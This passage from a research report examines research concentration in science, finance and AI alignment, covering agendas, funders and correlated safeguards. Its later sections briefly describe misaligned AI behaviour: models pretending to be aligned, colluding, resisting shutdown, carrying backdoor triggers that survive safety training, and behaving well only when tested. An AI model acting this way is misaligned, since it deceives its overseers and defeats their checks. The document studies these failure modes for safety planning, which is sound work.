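Hill and Stein tested whether work on promising proteins is of lower quality only because those proteins are harder to study. They looked at structural-genomics groups, whose government funders want them to cover a wide variety of proteins. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20 percent of their structures ever appear in journals, compared with more than 80 percent of other teams' structures. The decline in quality for promising proteins was smaller in these groups than in other teams, which suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation. In a survey experiment covering several fields,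 researchers also said they would work faster and do fewer checks when Hill and Stein described a project as more competitive.

The structural-genomics groups can stand in for a planner who doesn't care who makes a discovery. Later work made up for most of the quality that other teams lost by rushing, but it usually took an entirely new experiment, typically costing $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971 making up for rushed work. They did not estimate how many teams a planner would have put on each protein, so we can't tell whether too many were working on the promising ones.

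Losing a race hurts these scientists less than it would in most of the models. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that losing teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school's magazine, reports that the losing teams' papers received 21 percent fewer citations and were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top journal.

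If the winner gets as many citations as it would have without a rival, a team with an even chance of winning can expect about 90 percent of that number. The tied-winner share would then be about 0.9, whereas a strict priority rule implies 0.5. If a rival is pursuing an approach with a 50 percent chance of success, a team would choose an independent approach only if that approach had more than a 47 percent chance. With a share of 0.5, the threshold would be 33 percent. The fear of losing a race may therefore do less to spread scientists across approaches than Strevens's argument suggests. However, citations are only part of the reward, and a prize committee may honor only the winner.

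### Familiar topics in biomedicine

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, used millions of biomedical abstracts to map which chemicals scientists had studied together. They used this map to distinguish papers that stayed close to established knowledge from papers that introduced new chemicals or made unusual connections. Scientists wrote far more papers of the first kind, and the proportions stayed nearly constant as knowledge grew.

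Innovative papers were more likely to have a large impact, but not by enough to make up for the greater risk of failing to publish. Foster and colleagues suggest that scientists who take this risk are gambling on extraordinary success. Like the drug companies, a scientist may therefore avoid risk even if nobody else's choice influences her. Foster and colleagues document conservative choices and give a plausible reason for them, but they don't estimate how conservative scientists should be.

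Familiar topics may also be popular for good reasons. He and Zhang (*On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, 2009) examined three decades of discoveries about how yeast genes and proteins interact. They found that biologists preferred familiar subjects to new ones, which slowed innovation, but also tended to study important ones earlier.

A field's history can also narrow the range of projects its scientists choose. According to *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* (2022), scientists combine only a small fraction of the known facts about compounds, genes and diseases into new discoveries. They do so faster when the facts come from papers close together in the citation network. This may be because scientists mostly learn from papers near their own. But some combinations may also be missing from the literature because they gave negative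 results that nobody published.

### AI tools and the spread of topics

A new tool can make research more alike if it works better on some topics than on others. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, accepted by *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences. They used a language model to identify about 311,000 papers that used AI methods, and another model to map papers so that those on similar topics were close together. They then measured how much of the map a random batch of papers spanned.

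Batches of papers that used AI covered a 4.6 percent narrower range of topics than batches of other papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences studied and in more than 70 percent of over two hundred smaller fields. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't, so individual scientists had good reason to use it.

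This doesn't show that science as a whole has become narrower. AI papers made up less than 1 percent of the total, so they could cluster around a few topics while other papers covered the rest. Most of the data also come from earlier kinds of machine learning. Evidence from the period since ChatGPT is preliminary but points in the same direction.

Hao and colleagues found that scientists used AI most where data were plentiful. A topic's popularity, impact and appeal to funders made almost no difference. Scientists therefore seem more likely to have converged on these topics because AI is useful there than because they were simply following fashion. Papers that build on the same AI paper are 22 percent less likely to cite one another, so some researchers may be duplicating work they don't know about.

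Papers that use AI look more original on a different measure. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) scored over a million papers on novelty and citations together. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to score in the top tenth. Both findings can be true. If ten biologists each apply a neural network to the same protein database in a new way, every paper may be original even though all ten are on similar topics.

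Large language models may have a similar effect on research plans. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, estimated from word choice how much applicants had used these models in grant proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and National Institutes of Health (NIH). They had confidential proposals from two universities and the public summaries of all grants. When the same investigator relied more on a language model, the proposal tended to be closer to what the agency had recently funded. In a ranking of 100 grants by distinctiveness, going from low to high use moved a grant down about 5 places at the NSF and about 4 at the NIH.

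Language models could have made only the wording more alike. To check, Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite summaries from 2021, and this barely changed their distinctiveness. The ideas therefore seem to have become more conventional too. Applicants who consult similar language models may be like Nakajima's searchers who repeat a common clue. But investigators might also use language models more for routine proposals, and Qian and colleagues report only an association.

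High use was associated with about a 4 percentage point higher chance of funding at the NIH, but made no clear difference at the NSF. Applicants who notice this may write conventional proposals because the NIH is more likely to fund them, even if they never look at each other's work.

### Concentration and excess

Only the COVID-19 study, among those described here, compares the number of companies on each kind of project with an estimate of what a planner would choose. The structural-genomics groups provide an approximate standard for quality but not for the choice of protein. The Medicare study shows the direction of the bias but doesn't measure how far companies are from the best level of novelty.

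| Study | What it compares | What it measures | Most likely mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan and colleagues | Companies' choices and a planner's | Excess, if the model is right | Low private returns on vaccines, and some racing |
| Hill and Stein | Competitive teams and groups that care less about priority | Excess haste | Racing for credit |
| Krieger and colleagues | Companies that gained more or less from Medicare | Direction of bias | Fear of running short of cash |
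| Foster and colleagues | Conservative and innovative papers | Concentration | Risk of failing to publish |
| Hao and colleagues | Papers with and without AI | Concentration | Plentiful data on some topics |
| Qian and colleagues | The same investigator with more or less use of language models | Concentration | Unclear |

None of these studies isolates copying. It is easier to isolate in financial data, because share prices sometimes change for reasons unrelated to a company's prospects.

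### Learning from a rival's share price

When many customers withdraw money from a mutual fund, the fund has to sell shares. This can push a company's share price down for a long time even if nothing has happened to the company. *Real Misvaluation Externalities* (Dessaint, Foucault and colleagues, 2015) used such forced sales to test whether managers respond to other companies' share prices.

The study calculated what each fund would have sold if it had kept the same mix of shares, because a fund's actual sales might reflect bad news about particular companies. In US data from 1996 to 2011, the average company cut its investment by about 5 percent when forced sales lowered the share prices of companies with similar products by one standard deviation.

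A sensible manager could make this mistake. Suppose she gives equal weight to her initial estimate, her own research and the value implied by a rival's share price. If forced sales lower that implied value by 30, she will lower her own estimate by 10. She could correct for this if she knew the sales were forced, but to an outsider they may look like a reaction to bad news.

The results fit this explanation. Companies responded more when their peers' prices were usually informative and less when their own managers seemed better informed. Other explanations fit less well. The companies' borrowing costs did not rise, and they were no more likely to lose their chief executive or become takeover targets. They also weren't just copying cuts in their peers' investment. Companies with several divisions cut investment in the division whose peers' prices had fallen, relative to the others. Trouble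 raising money would more likely have affected the whole company.

Dessaint and colleagues provide strong evidence that managers act on what others appear to believe, even when those beliefs are misleading. The managers still used their own information, and they learned from prices rather than copying other managers' decisions, so this isn't an informational cascade.

### Careers of forecasters and fund managers

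Economists have tested whether people with more reputation to lose are more likely to conform. In 1999, John Graham compared the advice in investment newsletters with that of Value Line, a well-known newsletter. Analysts were more likely to follow Value Line if they had a high reputation or low ability, or if their private signals were highly correlated. This fits a model in which analysts protect their reputations by copying when they have little useful evidence of their own. The finding about correlated signals is weaker evidence of copying, because people with similar information will often agree anyway.

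Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison found that younger mutual fund managers were more likely than older ones to lose their jobs after their funds performed poorly. Younger managers also held more conventional portfolios and took less of the kind of risk that makes a fund's results differ from the market's.

In 2000, Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon found a similar pattern among analysts who forecast company earnings. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones and were more likely to lose their jobs after making bold forecasts, even when the forecasts were equally accurate. This is better evidence of reputational herding than similar forecasts alone, because it shows that employers punished boldness as well as mistakes.

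It doesn't rule out learning, however. Inexperienced analysts may have less evidence of their own, in which case they should rely more on other people's forecasts even if their jobs are safe. They could also be influenced by both learning and concern for their jobs.

These results conflict with some of the reputation models. Prendergast and Stole predict that people exaggerate their own information early in their careers and become too conservative later, but younger fund managers and analysts were more conventional than older ones. Graham's finding on reputation seems to conflict with the other two studies, since young managers have had little time to build a reputation. A newsletter with a good name and a young analyst with an insecure job may both have a lot to lose, so reputation and age may both be poor measures of the pressure to conform.

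Investors also have to see each other's choices in time to copy them. Bikhchandani and Sharma doubt that fund managers learn about one another's holdings of a particular stock soon enough to do this. They think herding is more likely across a whole industry or country, where investors can see general trends.

Venture capital is closer to research, because its investors choose among untested ideas, and their investments come in waves. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2008), in *Thought and Behavior Contagion in Capital Markets*, warn that these waves do not prove irrational copying, since investors may be responding to the same change in conditions. Paul Gompers and colleagues reported in 2008 that when stock prices made an industry look attractive, the venture capitalists who knew it best increased their investments the most, and their success rate did not fall much. This suggests they were responding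 to shared evidence, because we would expect more copying among investors who knew less.

Waves do not always make investors more cautious. A 2013 study by Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf found that companies that first received venture capital in busy periods were more likely to go bankrupt, but those that reached the stock market were worth more and had more patents. Investors seem to have backed riskier and more original companies when money was plentiful, much as drug companies with more cash developed more novel drugs. A crowded, fashionable industry can therefore still contain a wide variety of projects.

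### Where field data and experiments disagree

Participants in the urn experiments tended to trust their own evidence too much, while young analysts and fund managers stay close to the consensus. The participants could not lose a job for disagreeing, so people may be naturally inclined to follow their own evidence but conform when their employers punish boldness.

The finding that managers reacted to misleading share prices is also consistent with the experiments. Dessaint and colleagues showed that managers gave these prices some weight, but didn't show that they gave them too much. A manager who trusted her own evidence too much would still react to a rival's price, but less strongly than she should.

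The experimental and field evidence agree less about people with good information. In March and Ziegelmeyer's experiment, participants with the best signals abandoned them too readily, but in the field data, better-informed managers responded less to their peers' prices, as they should. This may be because managers, unlike the participants, regularly work with the kind of evidence they have to judge. The field data don't show what the right response would be, so managers may still respond too much.

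Changing prices discouraged herding in Cipriani and Guarino's experiment, but in the field, prices misled companies. The experimenters changed their price only in response to trades by people with some evidence about the asset. In real markets, prices can also fall because mutual funds sell shares when their customers want cash.

The greatest difference is how long similar behavior lasts. Most cascades in Goeree and colleagues' experiment broke after a few guesses, while biomedical scientists have favored conservative strategies for decades. Participants in the experiment could earn more by correcting a mistake. A scientist who prefers a familiar topic because it is easier to publish on isn't mistaken about her own interests, so new evidence about which topics are promising may not change her choice.

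## How alike alignment organizations' research is

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act as people intend and study how such systems could fail to do so. They work at AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, at nonprofits and universities, and at government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute.

### Counting research agendas

A *research agenda* is a sustained line of work built on one approach, and several organizations may share one. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by the research consultancy Arb Research, sorts a year of public work into about 70 agendas. It lists papers and posts from each and, for most agendas, estimates the number of full-time staff. The table shows nine of the agendas.

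| Agenda | What researchers try to do | Estimated full-time staff | Listed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust a model until its outputs are better | More than 500 | 43 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a model | 100–200 | 33 |
| Red-teaming | Attack models to find out how they fail | 100 or more | 57 |
| Sparse coding | Break a model's internal activity into concepts people can understand | 50–100 | 44 |
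| Control | Get useful work from a model that may be trying to cause harm | 5–50 | 22 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Use weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 2–20 | 4 |
| Scientist AI | Build an AI that explains and predicts but doesn't act | 1–10 | 2 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Develop a mathematical theory of agents and their alignment | 3 | 6 |
| Debate | Have AIs argue against each other before a judge | Not given | 6 |

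By these estimates, researchers are spread unevenly across many agendas. The estimates add up to about 2,500 people, using the middle of each range, or the minimum where Arb gives only a minimum. About a fifth of these people work on iterative alignment, while 18 agendas have at most ten people each. Two people picked at random would share an agenda only about 6 percent of the time.

That figure depends on how finely Arb divided the field. If we group the same people under Arb's seven broad headings, such as interpretability and evaluations, two people picked at random would share a heading about 31 percent of the time. The field has no natural divisions that would show which figure is right. Arb counts work as one agenda if it has similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators."

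The largest organizations' research overlaps more than a list of 70 agendas might suggest. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Redwood Research all work on control. Some small groups pursue agendas that few others work on. The Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, is trying to formalize explanations of what a neural network does, in order to predict rare and extreme behavior without observing it.

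Many agendas also address the same few problems. For about 60 of them, Arb guessed which problems each would help solve if it succeeded. Nearly half might help with AI systems whose goals generalize badly to new situations, and almost as many with systems that can fool their human supervisors. Only six address the worry that capable AI systems will naturally resist correction. This uneven spread may be a sign of crowding, but researchers may also have found fewer promising ways to work on resistance to correction.

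### What the counts leave out

Arb used only public information and spent about two hours on each entry. It mostly found work that was already clear enough to write a paper about, so it probably missed many early and unusual ideas.

The review also missed research that companies don't publish. At least five times as many people work on iterative alignment as on sparse coding, but the review lists one fewer output for it. This is probably because most iterative alignment staff train commercial models and publish little of what they learn. Readers therefore can't tell from the review how similar companies' unpublished projects are.

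Arb lists some work under more than one agenda. A paper by Alex Cloud and colleagues on how models pass on traits through hidden signals in data appears under three. Projects with the same label can also differ. Arb's "debate" category includes both a formal protocol for supervising AI systems and a study of whether AI debates help people assess controversial claims. If the protocol failed, we would learn little about the study.

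The review had about 300 links in 2024 and about 800 in 2025. Arb attributes the increase partly to searching harder, so it is poor evidence that the field has become more varied.

The number of alignment researchers depends on what counts as alignment. *PSA*, a 2026 forum post, argued that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. It listed as exceptions the Alignment Research Center, a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and scattered individuals. It said most other safety researchers do less direct work, such as evaluations and control.

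One reply to the post called this a significant overstatement and estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, including those who try to make today's models more honest or easier to supervise. But it agreed that researchers have invested much more in incremental improvements than in methods meant to work no matter how capable AI becomes. So the two sides disagreed more about what counts as alignment work than about where most of the effort goes.

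A landscape analysis by Michael Dickens, commissioned by the research organization Rethink Priorities, covers 34 areas and 77 organizations. These figures are of little use for comparing alignment research, because he set technical work aside to concentrate on policy advocacy and animal welfare. Dickens writes that much current safety work is most useful if AI takes more than 15 years to transform society, while forecasts give a 25 to 75 percent chance that it will do so within 5 to 10 years. If it does, dissimilar projects could fail together because they may all be unfinished.

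### Too correlated or too scattered

People in the field have long disagreed about whether its research is too similar. One argument from 2022 was that alignment needed many more uncorrelated approaches. Several new organizations, including Anthropic and Redwood Research, were doing different work from the older Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but their projects were similar to each other because they built on current machine learning and related ideas about supervision.

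If researchers independently choose the same agenda because each finds it the most promising, their agreement is evidence in its favor. But too many researchers can work on one approach even when they are all right that it is the best, as in the earlier example of two laboratories with the same evidence.

Nate Soares of MIRI argued that various research proposals neglect the same hard problem. He thinks an AI's abilities may at some point extend quickly to many new areas, while its training to behave well does not carry over. If so, proposals that differ in method could all fail at that point.

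He has also complained that leading alignment researchers don't build on one another's work. He says each talented newcomer sets off in a new direction, so four times as many researchers wouldn't finish the work in a quarter of the time. He considers this a healthy way for a field to begin, but he worries that adding people can't speed up the field much.

Trying a variety of approaches helps most when the time needed is very uncertain. If every researcher's approach would work after exactly 30 years, adding researchers with new approaches would save no time. If each approach instead took between 20 and 40 years, with every length equally likely, one researcher would need 30 years on average, and the first of nine would finish after an average of 22. Adding more researchers could never bring the time below 20 years. If each approach had the same small chance of succeeding in any given month,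 and took 30 years on average, the first of ten would succeed after an average of three years.

This calculation assumes the approaches are independent. If all ten relied on the same assumption, and it had an even chance of being false, half the time none of them would ever succeed.

The two complaints are compatible, because researchers may be too scattered to help one another and still depend on the same assumption. They also concern somewhat different groups. Soares had in mind a handful of researchers with their own, often theoretical, visions, while the call for variety was mostly about organizations.

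How much researchers' work differs may also change over time. The theorist Abram Demski, whom Arb quotes, described a decade in which research partners slowly drifted apart over matters of taste. More recently, he and his usual colleagues found that their separate explorations had led them to "a shared space."

### Why the number of agendas is the wrong measure

Arb divides iterative alignment into six smaller agendas, which intervene at different stages, from a model's initial training to its use. But it gives all six the same general rationale, which rests on many assumptions, including that AI progress is fairly smooth, that models learn roughly human concepts, and that an AI would find it hard to deceive people successfully on its first attempt. If one of these assumptions is false, all six may fail together.

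Suppose that ten agendas all need the same assumption, which has a 50 percent chance of being true. If it is true, each agenda independently has a 20 percent chance of success, so each has a 10 percent chance overall. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 45 percent. If the ten agendas each had the same 10 percent chance but shared no assumption, that chance would be about 65 percent. With 70 agendas, it would be about 50 percent with the shared assumption and more than 99.9 percent without it.

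An eleventh agenda that needed the same assumption would raise the chance of success by about one percentage point, while an independent agenda with a 10 percent chance of success would raise it by more than five. Either would add one to a count of agendas, so the count doesn't reflect this difference.

### Stacking imperfect safeguards

In most of the economic models in earlier sections, only the best result has value. Alignment differs because developers can apply several techniques to the same AI system. A second successful technique may also be valuable, but only if it works when the first one fails.

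Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use a simple calculation to show why it matters whether safeguards fail together. If ten safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance of disaster is still 10 percent, which is ten times the chance with a single safeguard that fails 1 percent of the time.

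Even a weak correlation removes most of the benefit. Suppose each safeguard still fails 10 percent of the time, but one percentage point of that comes from a condition that defeats all ten at once. The correlation between any two safeguards is about 0.09, but the chance that all ten fail is at least 1 percent, which is 100 million times higher than if they were independent.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails under different conditions from the others. For example, if developers already have a technique that fails 10 percent of the time, adding one that fails 5 percent of the time, but only when the first does, leaves a 5 percent risk that both fail. Adding an independent technique that fails 30 percent of the time leaves a 3 percent risk.

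They also see value in keeping some techniques in reserve. For instance, if AI systems began to resist being shut down, developers would benefit from already having another way to train them.

### Which conditions defeat which techniques

Dung and Mai compared seven real alignment techniques to see how independent they might be. They looked for *failure modes*, conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. Without running experiments, they reasoned from the literature about whether each of seven general conditions would be a failure mode for each technique.

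Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. AI feedback replaces some or all of the people with a model that follows written principles. Weak-to-strong generalization trains a capable model on the judgments of a weaker supervisor.

The others are debate, Scientist AI, representation engineering and iterated amplification. Researchers using representation engineering find the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task into easier parts for AI systems to solve, and developers train new systems on the combined results.

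The table summarizes Dung and Mai's discussion of each technique. "Yes" means that the condition could make the technique fail.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept high costs or weaker performance | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
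| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AI learns early on to pretend to be aligned | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude with one another | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Further training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehavior | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
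| Good behavior in training generalizes in dangerous ways | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The three techniques that are easiest to adopt share five of the seven failure modes. Weak-to-strong generalization and AI feedback share six. Using all three would therefore provide much less protection than using three independent techniques. The three are also among the easiest to combine because they all work with models that have already learned most of their abilities. Scientist AI would need a new kind of training, and nobody knows how well it would combine with the others.

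Some experimental evidence supports the concern about shared failures. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which a model misbehaved whenever its prompt contained a hidden trigger. Human feedback, training on examples of good behavior and training against attacks could fail to remove this behavior, even when used together.

Other combinations look better. Debate might expose a model that is pretending to be aligned, and representation engineering doesn't depend on judges being able to evaluate a model's work. Their only clear shared failure mode is dangerous generalization, but researchers have not yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model. In the table, Scientist AI and representation engineering share no failure modes, which helps only if developers can combine them.

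Dung and Mai describe Scientist AI and iterated amplification as having the fewest failure modes. But their own discussion gives iterated amplification four failure modes and representation engineering only two. They call the analysis exploratory and highly uncertain, and other experts could easily fill in some cells differently.

The table also shows which conditions could make a technique fail, but not how likely those conditions are. Two techniques that share five unlikely failure modes could be safer together than two that share one likely failure mode. Dangerous generalization could make six of the seven techniques fail, so its probability matters more than the number of rows in which the techniques match.

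Dung and Mai considered only techniques that make a system safe through its training or design. They left out safety evaluations and methods of monitoring a deployed system, which they consider promising additions because they work so differently from those techniques. Even these may share some failure modes with training. For example, a model that can detect when it is being tested could behave well in both training and a safety evaluation, then misbehave once deployed.

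## Which mechanisms plausibly operate among alignment organizations

Nobody has directly tested why alignment organizations choose similar research agendas. We can only compare the conditions each mechanism requires with public facts about these organizations, so most of the conclusions here are inferences.

### What a second success pays

In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, rival teams choose approaches that are too similar if unusual approaches are less promising and a team still earns much of the reward when its rival also succeeds.

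Alignment researchers probably do keep much of the reward when another group succeeds first, because no patent or single prize goes to the winner. They compete for papers, jobs and grants, and can earn all of these by building on somebody else's success. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), for example, are tools that break a model's internal activity into concepts people can understand. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, refined the usual way of training SAEs and appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

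Nobody has measured the tied-winner share in alignment. Suppose it is 0.9, roughly what citations suggest for structural biology, and that the leading agenda has a 10 percent chance of success. If two researchers on that agenda would succeed or fail together, one of them would switch to an independent agenda only if its chance of success were above 9.1 percent. If its chance were 9 percent, both would stay, and the chance of a solution would be 10 percent, compared with 18 percent if one switched.

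AI companies also need alignment methods for their own products. Whether this encourages duplication depends on whether they share what they find. In the earlier example, the two approaches have 50 and 30 percent chances of working. If each of two companies can use only the methods it develops itself, both choose the 50 percent approach. If they publish their methods, a company whose rival is pursuing that approach has a 50 percent chance of getting a working method if it does the same, and a 65 percent chance if it tries the other approach. It therefore tries the other approach, as a planner would want, although it may be tempted to do no research and rely on its rival's.

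Companies share some of their work. For example, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free set of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024). But companies keep most of their work on commercial models private, so duplication is probably greatest there.

### Researchers who only want the problem solved

Someone who wants the problem solved and doesn't care who solves it would ask how much she could add to each agenda, which Kitcher's truth-seekers don't do.

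Arb estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment and three on the learning-theoretic agenda. Suppose each doubling of an agenda's staff adds a fixed amount of value. A newcomer would then add more value in iterative alignment only if doubling its staff were worth more than about 170 times as much as doubling the staff of the learning-theoretic agenda. An altruist might still believe this if, say, she thought the theory could not be ready in time.

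Altruists can still crowd into the same project by accident if they choose at the same time without talking to each other. But alignment researchers can usually see what others are working on and switch later, so such accidents should be rare.

More serious obstacles are that a new agenda may need several people before it makes any progress, and that even altruists need someone to pay their salaries. Still, altruism by itself seems more likely to reduce crowding than to cause it, which is consistent with the field's many tiny agendas.

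### Who pays for alignment research

Researchers outside companies depend on a few philanthropic funders. The table uses figures from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest published by a platform that also makes grants.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | How it finds projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mostly its own research, with some open calls |
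| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | No applications for AI safety work |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Its own research, with occasional open calls |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Mostly its own research |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 | No unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Applications, judged by part-time recommenders |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Applications, judged by part-time evaluators |
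| Six smaller funders | 32 | 93 | Varies |

Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) accounts for about 72 percent of the 2025 total and 54 percent of the total expected for 2026. These shares are rough because many amounts are estimates, some money is counted twice, and the totals include work other than alignment research. They also leave out what AI companies spend on their own staff.

The funders are less independent than they appear in the table. Coefficient gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and is one of the backers of Lightcone Commons. However, those two funds use their own evaluators, so the same donor may support different kinds of work.

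### How funders judge proposals

Reputational herding requires evaluators to treat an unusual choice, or a lone failure, as a sign of low ability. Funders do look at past success. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, a small grantmaker, lists track record among its criteria in *Our grantmaking process*, and Open Philanthropy did the same in a call for work on AI governance.

But two facts should weaken reputational herding. The ARM Fund also says that if success would be valuable enough, it will support projects that will probably fail, and that it will support projects that would teach funders something. Funders can also read a researcher's arguments and results, so they don't have to guess her ability from her choice of agenda.

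How funders combine opinions may matter more. At the ARM Fund, managers score each application from −5 to 5 and approve it if the average is above a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. A proposal with scores of 4, 3 and 3 averages 3.3 and passes, while one with scores of 5, 5 and −3 averages 2.3 and fails. Averaging therefore works against projects that divide opinion, though it also helps block projects that one manager thinks are dangerous.

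Coefficient Giving now needs fewer people to agree on a grant. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator, so a proposal that divides reviewers could pass. Some other funders let individuals decide alone. For example, at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, about 40 people can each approve grants from a budget of $400,000 to $500,000.

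### A dominant funder as a planner

A funder that pays for most of a field can put one team on each approach, which competing researchers cannot do. Like the single owner of two laboratories, it gains nothing from a duplicate success.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has tried to steer researchers toward less crowded work. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), which offered about $40 million for technical research, it asked for methods of finding concepts inside models that go beyond sparse autoencoders, which it described as the most widely studied approach. In 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind*, a search for founders to work on basic problems that nobody has taken on.

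The same call for proposals could also make research more alike. It listed 21 research areas, marked eight as favorites, and gave priority to applications within the list. It set a high bar for three areas, including new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligent AI. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list favored topics its evaluators knew well. A researcher who needs a grant has good reason to choose a favored topic, even if she thinks another topic is more promising and working on that one wouldn't hurt her reputation.

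A single funder's mistakes also affect the whole field. Suppose a funder rejects a good agenda 40 percent of the time. Three such funders judging it independently would all reject it only 6.4 percent of the time.

Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* gives a different reason for the gaps in the field. It says that most useful activities have no significant project, mainly because funders don't receive promising applications for them. If so, a planner with plenty of money can still lack people to assign. But researchers may not propose projects they expect funders to reject, so a lack of applications doesn't prove a lack of interest.

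### Selection for work that shows progress

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) claims that most alignment researchers work on easy problems instead of the obstacles to human survival. He compares them to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He mostly assumes that this is true and tries to explain how the field got this way.

His main explanation is selection. One newcomer spends a few months on how to get an AI to reveal what it knows, sees no progress, and moves to another field. Another newcomer works on debate, gets some small but tangible results, and stays. Funders support him because they can see his results, though nobody can easily measure whether those results help align a dangerous AI.

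Researchers can become concentrated on easy agendas without copying one another if those on hard agendas leave the field more often. Suppose 100 newcomers divide evenly between hard and easy agendas, and at the end of each grant half of those on hard agendas and a tenth of those on easy ones leave. After three grants, about 6 people remain on hard agendas and 36 on easy ones, so about 85 percent of the remaining researchers work on easy agendas.

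Wentworth adds that people "flinch" from hard problems. A newcomer who reaches the core of a problem and sees no way to begin turns to an easier version, then finds a reason why it is useful. He also describes a version of selection inside companies, in which a chief executive who wants to build powerful AI first will tend to adopt the safety theory easiest to reconcile with doing so. As a remedy, he suggests recruiting people with about the technical background of a physics postdoc and letting them form a mostly separate community.

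One later reviewer of the essay objected that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible, because researchers should prefer problems they can make progress on. The reviewer thought Wentworth was largely complaining that other people's taste in research differed from his own, but agreed that companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy. Another reviewer liked the account of flinching but argued that people can do great work by following their curiosity without aiming directly at the whole problem.

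Others replied that theorists disagree about which problems are hard, so many people who take on the problems they think are hard may spend years on the wrong one. Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones to work on. His selection model therefore explains why agendas would become more alike, but it doesn't establish whether they are too alike.

### Whether researchers copy one another's choices

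An informational cascade requires that people see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. Alignment researchers can often see both. In April 2024, for example, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that its two main goals were to study how SAEs work and to apply them to larger models, and it published partial results and failures alongside the announcement.

Researchers also argue about one another's agendas in public and at length, which makes newcomers less likely to mistake an agenda's popularity for strong evidence in its favor.

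Some evidence, especially about failures, remains private. When Wentworth's first newcomer gives up, the next person to consider her problem may never learn why. A company may also have unpublished results on its own models. Nobody yet knows which agendas would work on a superintelligent AI, so researchers may discover a mistake late. Cascades are therefore possible, but they seem more likely when researchers choose a method for company models than when they debate theory in public.

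Funders might copy one another too. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, raised more than $30 million from Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes this as a vote of confidence in its research agenda. That description is reasonable if each funder judged the agenda independently, but misleading if some relied on the others' decisions. The announcement doesn't show which happened.

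### Shared training, models and AI tools

Researchers who learned the subject the same way may make the same choices without copying anyone. Wentworth blames recruitment through student clubs associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, for this. A reply disputed his explanation using data from MATS, a large mentoring program. Only about 20 percent of recent MATS participants were undergraduates, and student groups brought in fewer applicants than personal recommendations, social media posts and online courses.

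Newcomers may share a reading list even if they come from different places. Open Philanthropy published a guide to its 21 areas, with about a hundred example projects, as a resource for people starting in alignment. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, according to Manifund, and has taken over Coefficient's career grants. The same organization can therefore introduce someone to the field and pay for their first project.

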